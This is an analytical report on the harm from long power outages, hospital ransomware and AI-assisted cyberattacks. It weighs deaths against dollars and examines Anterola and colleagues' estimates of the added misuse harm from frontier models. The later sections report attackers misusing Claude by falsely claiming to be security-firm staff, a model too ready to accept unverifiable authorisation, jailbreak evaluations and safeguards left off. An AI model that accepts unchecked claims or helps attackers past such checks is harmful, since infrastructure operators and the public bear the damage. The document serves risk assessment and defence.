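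Deaths depend on how long an outage lasts, but they need not rise in proportion to its length. A battery that runs a breathing machine for eight hours is enough for a six-hour outage but not a two-day one. Homes also take time to cool. Spain's blackout lasted about ten hours in most places and came in mild spring weather, which fits its low rate of excess deaths. The Texas rate was about seven times as high, after an average of 42 hours without power in freezing temperatures. Because the two outages differed in both season and duration, comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

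Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that backup power, elderly care and how long the power was off could explain part of the difference between Spain and Portugal, but they had no local data on restoration times to test this. Backup generators keep hospital patients alive, but they can also kill people at home through carbon monoxide poisoning when households run portable ones in a garage.

### Deaths from ransomware in hospitals

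Ransomware can disable a hospital without a power cut. Staff lose access to patient records, scans and test results, and the hospital often sends ambulances elsewhere. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured the effect on patients in the United States by matching a database of ransomware attacks with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the database, 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021 affected a total of 163 hospitals.

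The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients whom the same hospitals had admitted in the previous five weeks and discharged before the attack. Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would mislead, because a hospital that turns ambulances away treats a different mix of patients.

These two groups differ even without an attack, because people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked. Suppose that at those hospitals, 3% of the earlier patients died and 6% of those still there on the comparison date died, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the figures at attacked hospitals were 3% and 7.3%, the gap would be 4.3 points. The attack's estimated effect would be the difference between the two gaps,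 1.3 points.

The real result was close to this. The death rate in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later. The standard errors imply ranges of about 0.4 to 2.1 and 0.5 to 2.3 points. Neprash and colleagues express the increases as 34% and 38% of the average death rate among all the patients studied. But patients still in hospital already had a higher death rate than that average, so the increase is nearer 20% to 25% of the rate they would otherwise have faced.

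### What could bias the hospital result

Attacked hospitals were larger than the matched ones, less often rural, and had a higher death rate in 2019 (3.1% against 2.7%). The method cancels out differences that stay constant. The comparison with hospitals attacked later guards against differences that change over time, since those hospitals attracted attackers too. No measured variable predicted when an attack would come. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and made them less certain.

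A more serious doubt is that an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no rise in deaths within 30 days. The rise in hospital deaths would overstate the loss of life if the attacks brought some deaths forward by a few weeks, or if hospitals were slower to discharge dying patients, who then died on the ward instead of at home. Alternatively, the 30-day figures could be too noisy to show a real effect. The draft's estimates for deaths in hospital were also lower, at 0.77 and 1.2 points, so the result depends somewhat on how the researchers set up the comparison.

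Other biases make the effect look smaller. Many attacks caused little disruption, and including them lowers the average. In the draft, the 31 attacks with reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care raised deaths by 1.28 to 1.87 points. The increase for Black patients was about 2.2 points. Any undisclosed attacks on the comparison hospitals would also lower the estimate.

According to the email security company Paubox, the draft put the total at 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, which is less than one per attack. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the diverted patients, and the death rate among their own patients did not measurably rise. If an attack hit every hospital in a region, no neighbouring hospital could take in patients. Even if the death rate rose by only the measured 1.27 percentage points, such an attack would cause about 50 extra deaths if 4,000 Medicare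 patients were in hospital when it hit.

Attackers can also reach many hospitals through one supplier. On June 3, 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Manx Radio reports that it delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and postponed more than 1,000 operations. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly, and the hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to the death. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first death that health officials have publicly linked to a cyberattack.

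The one confirmed death is a minimum. The hospital trust could identify that death because it investigated the patient's care in detail. If a delayed cancer treatment shortens someone's life by a year, the death will come long after the attack, and probably nobody will connect the two.

### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

Economists convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use. This value doesn't measure what a person would accept for certain death.

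If each death is valued at about $10 million, the 702 excess deaths in Texas come to $7 billion, more than the estimated $4.3 billion value of the lost electricity. Using the official death count lowers the total to $2.5 billion. The 167 deaths in Spain come to about $1.7 billion, roughly as much as the employers' estimate of the economic loss. A risk estimate based only on lost output could therefore miss half of the harm or more.

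One objection to valuing every death at $10 million is that it ignores how much life each person lost. If $10 million stands for 40 more years of life, each year is worth $250,000. If the 167 people in Spain each died a week early, they lost about three years in total, worth less than $1 million. If they each lost ten years, the loss is worth about $420 million. Counting years measures deaths brought forward more accurately, but it also values an 85-year-old's life at a fraction of a 30-year-old's, which many people find unacceptable.

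The wage evidence is also a poor match for an attack. Workers who take a risky job have some choice and are paid for the risk, unlike people in a blackout. Poorer people accept less money for the same risk because they need it more, so a value based on their own choices would give their deaths less weight. Regulators avoid this by using one figure for everyone, but that figure doesn't reflect what each person would choose.

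Adding deaths to economic losses can also count some harm twice, because a family's willingness to pay for electricity in a freeze already partly reflects its fear of dying without heat. Deaths are also permanent, while a factory can make up lost production with overtime.

Deaths and financial damage are better reported separately and combined only when a decision requires it. California's law sets separate limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. It does not require anyone to treat the two as equivalent, which would value each casualty at $20 million.

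## How large is the remaining risk today?

Nobody has measured how much harm the misuse of today's frontier models adds. Developers mostly describe the risk in words, but Anterola and colleagues estimated it in dollars in July 2026. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, their central estimates range from under $10 million to about $136 billion a year, depending on who can use it. The infrastructure part of these estimates depends on a few assumptions, and changing one of them can raise that part more than a hundredfold.

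### What developers say

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026 and said its "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" made this possible. The case for the release therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it concluded that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". When the classifiers detect cyber work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An attacker detected by the classifiers can still use Opus 4.8, so whatever added risk that model poses remains.

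In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, refused malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to go along with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. The state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 made this kind of claim when its members posed as staff of security firms. Protection depends more on filters and identity checks when a model accepts such claims more readily.

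The same summary rates the risks from automated AI research and from misalignment as "low", but gives cyber misuse neither a rating nor a probability. The misalignment rating was "very low" until Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The misalignment rating covers the model's own behaviour, not deliberate misuse by people. OpenAI's September judgment on GPT-6 Astra covered misuse, but the company said only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

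A word like "low" can cover very different risks. Many people would call both a 1% and a 0.1% annual chance of an attack low. For an attack that would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year at 1% and $10 million a year at 0.1%.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what result would have crossed it. His request is fair, because nobody outside the company can tell how close the model came without an answer.

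METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which claimed that the catastrophic risk from a model automating research was "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, even after seeing non-public material that Anthropic shared for the review. The review did not cover misuse, but an unsupported rating of misuse risk would be open to the same criticism.

Any risk rating also depends on the safeguards being switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The added risk was probably small, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But a red team could have tested the filters thoroughly without learning that they weren't applied to some conversations.

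### A dollar estimate

Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year in global cyber harm, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from earlier research that combined British and American victim surveys with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

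They divide the baseline among ten kinds of attack. For each, they estimate how many extra attempts public access to Mythos Preview would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. The table combines some of these categories.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and stolen accounts | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
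| Simple malicious software | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Invoice fraud and similar deception | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Unknown flaws, and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
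| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale attacks | $12 billion | 2% | 0.1% | $0.002 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are weak. All except the $500 billion baseline and a test result behind the 60% are the paper's own assumptions, which it calls "author-calibrated priors". The paper also sets the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion. The large share from common crimes such as phishing is therefore an assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

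The total includes only harm from extra attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives to attackers who were already active. If those attackers also reached the higher success rates in the first five rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion, more than twice the published figure.

The 60% success rate against large companies is probably too high, because it comes from AISI's corporate range, where the model started inside an undefended network. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the chance of success at each step of such an attack, and multiplying those chances gives 8.4%. At that rate, the added harm at large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total would fall to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold difference between the two rates as an open question.

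By these figures, even a model that never completed the range would add $49.9 billion a year in harm. If so, models released publicly well before Mythos Preview had already added tens of billions of dollars. Crime totals cannot show whether this happened, because a 10% increase would be undetectable in a baseline that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### How much depends on access

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for each release condition.

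| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Near zero | Under $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted access also rests on the assumptions that identity checks stop nearly all low-skilled criminals and that state groups can get through by posing as legitimate customers.

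To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). That figure would be about 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. By this estimate, vetted access is strict enough, but ordinary filters are far too weak.

Fable 5.2 does not fit neatly into the table because it is public but has much stronger safeguards than a filter that stops only half of misuse. A model with the abilities assumed here would add $6.8 billion a year if those safeguards left 10% of the exposure, and $0.7 billion if they left 1%. Anthropic's failure to find a critical jailbreak is evidence that the percentage is low, but not enough to estimate it. For that, auditors would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often monitoring misses misuse, how often thieves take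 over approved accounts and how secure the model's weights are.

Anterola and colleagues use California's $1 billion figure for a single incident as the reference for a year's total. Much of that total comes from small crimes, such as about 1.9 million extra successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each.

In their model, a successful attack costs more than $1 billion on average in only two categories, infrastructure disruption ($3 billion) and national-scale attacks ($10 billion). Together, these account for about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or one about every 380 years. By the same figures, public access to Mythos Preview would exceed the annual reference 68 times over, but would have only about a 0.3% chance a year of causing an incident of the size the law describes.

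### Why the infrastructure figure is so small

Infrastructure disruption accounts for about $7 million of the $67.9 billion, or 0.01%. This estimate depends on two questionable assumptions, one that raises it and one that lowers it, so it doesn't establish that developers could almost ignore attacks on power and water.

The baseline looks too high. Anterola and colleagues assume 60 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, which means six successful attacks a year, costing an average of $3 billion each. Known attacks on power and water systems fall far short of this. The 2016 attack in Kyiv, for instance, cut off electricity worth at most $2.5 million.

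The estimated effect of AI looks too low. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds about one attempt a year, with a 0.2% chance of success, because it attracts less skilled people who mostly fail. They assume it gives no help to the skilled groups behind the original 60 attempts, arguing that such operations need rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent, which Mythos Preview would not supply. However, the simulated experts in SaferAI's study expected AI to raise the risk to electricity companies, and skilled groups short of staff have an obvious use for a model that can work on several networks at once.

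If the model raised those groups' chance of success from 10% to 11%, the added harm would be 60 × 1% × $3 billion, or $1.8 billion a year, which is 250 times the published figure. If the true baseline were one successful attack every ten years instead of six a year, the same relative increase in success would add only $30 million a year. Because fairly ordinary changes to the assumptions move the estimate between $7 million and $1.8 billion, the published $7 million is no reason to treat infrastructure as a minor part of the risk.

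### Two outages with the same expected loss

Even a correct average would not show how large a single loss could be. Suppose one kind of attack has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion outage, and another has a 0.01% chance of causing a $500 billion outage. Both have an expected loss of $50 million a year. The $10 billion loss is near the top of the estimates for the 2003 North American blackout, and the $500 billion loss falls between the two main versions of the Lloyd's scenario.

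| | $10 billion outage | $500 billion outage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of at least one in 10 years | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one in 100 years | 39% | 1% |
| Years needed to cover one loss by saving $50 million a year | 200 | 10,000 |

In most years, neither outage happens and the loss is zero. If the smaller one happened, a large country could pay for the repairs and recover. The larger one would probably involve destroyed equipment and weeks without power, and it could kill many people. The dollar figure doesn't include those deaths. A government might sensibly spend more to prevent the larger outage, even though the expected losses are equal.

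All the inputs are multiplied, so doubling any one doubles the result. In practice, the input with the widest range of plausible values affects the result most. The $500 billion outage might cost anywhere from $250 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the expected loss between $25 million and $100 million. The yearly chance is much less certain. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million.

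This uncertainty also raises the expected loss. If chances of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right, the average chance is 0.037% and the expected loss is $185 million, almost four times the loss at the middle value. Most of that loss comes from the possibility that 0.1% is right. Research that ruled out 0.1% would therefore improve the estimate more than a better calculation of what a blackout costs.

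The $50 million total also includes attacks that would have happened without the model. If the model raised the chance of the larger outage from 0.01% to 0.015%, it would add $25 million a year. To add $1 billion a year, it would have to raise that chance to 0.21%, 21 times the original level. A limit of $1 billion a year in expected harm would allow a very large increase in the risk of a catastrophe if the model added little other harm.

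### Does the limited damage so far mean the risk is low?

The best reason to think the remaining risk is small is that the most capable models have caused little known harm. In all but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September, attackers used the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, which involved Fable or Mythos-class models, was an illicit attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, known as distillation. The confirmed effects of the summer's attacks on infrastructure were also modest, and nobody has shown that a frontier model caused them.

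Many people who could cause a long blackout have little reason to. Criminals can sell stolen records, but they earn nothing from a blackout unless someone pays a ransom. Governments have to fear retaliation. On this view, these potential attackers lacked a motive before AI and still lack one, and developers deny the strongest models to most of the people who do have a motive.

That evidence is fairly good for frequent attacks but weak for rare ones. With either outage in the example, the chance of three years without an incident is over 98%.

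Incident records also have gaps. The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The conference still lists misuse and risks to critical systems among the risks that have already caused considerable harm.

Motives can change faster than defences, as the war with Iran showed in 2026. The threat of retaliation also deters attackers only if the victim can tell who they are. Anthropic's investigators report that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. One person can now run a campaign that used to take a team, so a government could more plausibly blame its own attack on a lone hacker and would have less reason to fear retaliation. Investigators still have other evidence, such as the choice of targets, so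 AI weakens this deterrent but doesn't remove it.

### Are attackers or defenders gaining more?

Models' offensive abilities have clearly grown. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code. The first tests comparing it with GPT-5.5 showed only part of this improvement, because both models scored close to the maximum. Later models have improved further. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its September card.

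Attackers have also found ways to make defence harder. Security companies used to delay a hacking group each time they learned to recognise its software, because the group had to write something new. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report automated this rewriting, so detection delayed it much less. Anthropic also argues that unusual configurations no longer protect a system, because a model can work out how they operate. That matters for utilities, which often have old and unusual equipment. However, unfamiliar controllers did slow the models down in PLCBench.

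People who consider the risk small can reply that defenders have the same models, and often better ones. For example, Anthropic lets all its Enterprise customers scan their code with a product powered by Mythos 5.1, while an attacker without vetted access cannot use that model directly.

Anterola and colleagues leave this help for defenders out of their main estimate, so the $67.9 billion is gross harm. They estimate that the total would fall to about $43 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud, and to about $18 billion if it prevented all of that harm. They focus on common crimes because they judge defensive AI to be most mature there, though they did not measure this.

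The argument that AI could favour defenders is sound for email fraud. A large email provider sees millions of messages, can spot a pattern that no single victim would notice, and can protect all its customers at once. A water utility has no such provider to protect its pumps from intruders. Even when a manufacturer uses AI to find and repair a flaw in a controller, each utility that owns one still has to install the repair. The balance could therefore shift towards defenders in software generally but towards attackers in the water sector.

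Open-weight models make slow patching more dangerous. The recent gap between open and closed models suggests that an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027. Attackers would then be able to run it without safeguards. Defenders will have better models by then, but those will be little help to utilities that have not yet installed the previous year's patches.

### Project Watershed 250

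The United States is trying to help utilities that cannot protect themselves. On August 31, 2026, the Trump administration launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that gives water systems free cybersecurity and AI tools. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security company Dragos, help utilities find weaknesses and strengthen their defences (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*). The Texas Cyber Command oversees the work, with the Environmental Protection Agency and CISA as federal partners.

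The Texas water cybersecurity pilot addresses a shortage of money and security staff, and it may grow. The White House had been preparing similar efforts for other sectors before the summer's attacks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that any expansion to other states and rural communities would draw on lessons from Texas. *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes the programme as a possible national model.

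Free tools solve only part of the problem, because a small utility still needs someone to install the fixes, replace equipment that no longer gets patches and monitor the network after the pilot ends. The companies also benefit commercially if utilities keep using their products, although this does not make the initial help less useful.

The harm such a programme prevents depends on what limits the attackers. Suppose 1,000 utilities have poorly protected controllers, and a group has enough skilled people to attack 50 of them a year. If the programme secures 100, the group can choose its 50 from the remaining 900, and the number of attacks does not fall. If a model instead lets the group attack every weak utility, securing 100 prevents 100 attacks. Small programmes therefore become more valuable as AI removes the attackers' shortage of skilled people, but in this example 900 utilities would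 still be exposed.
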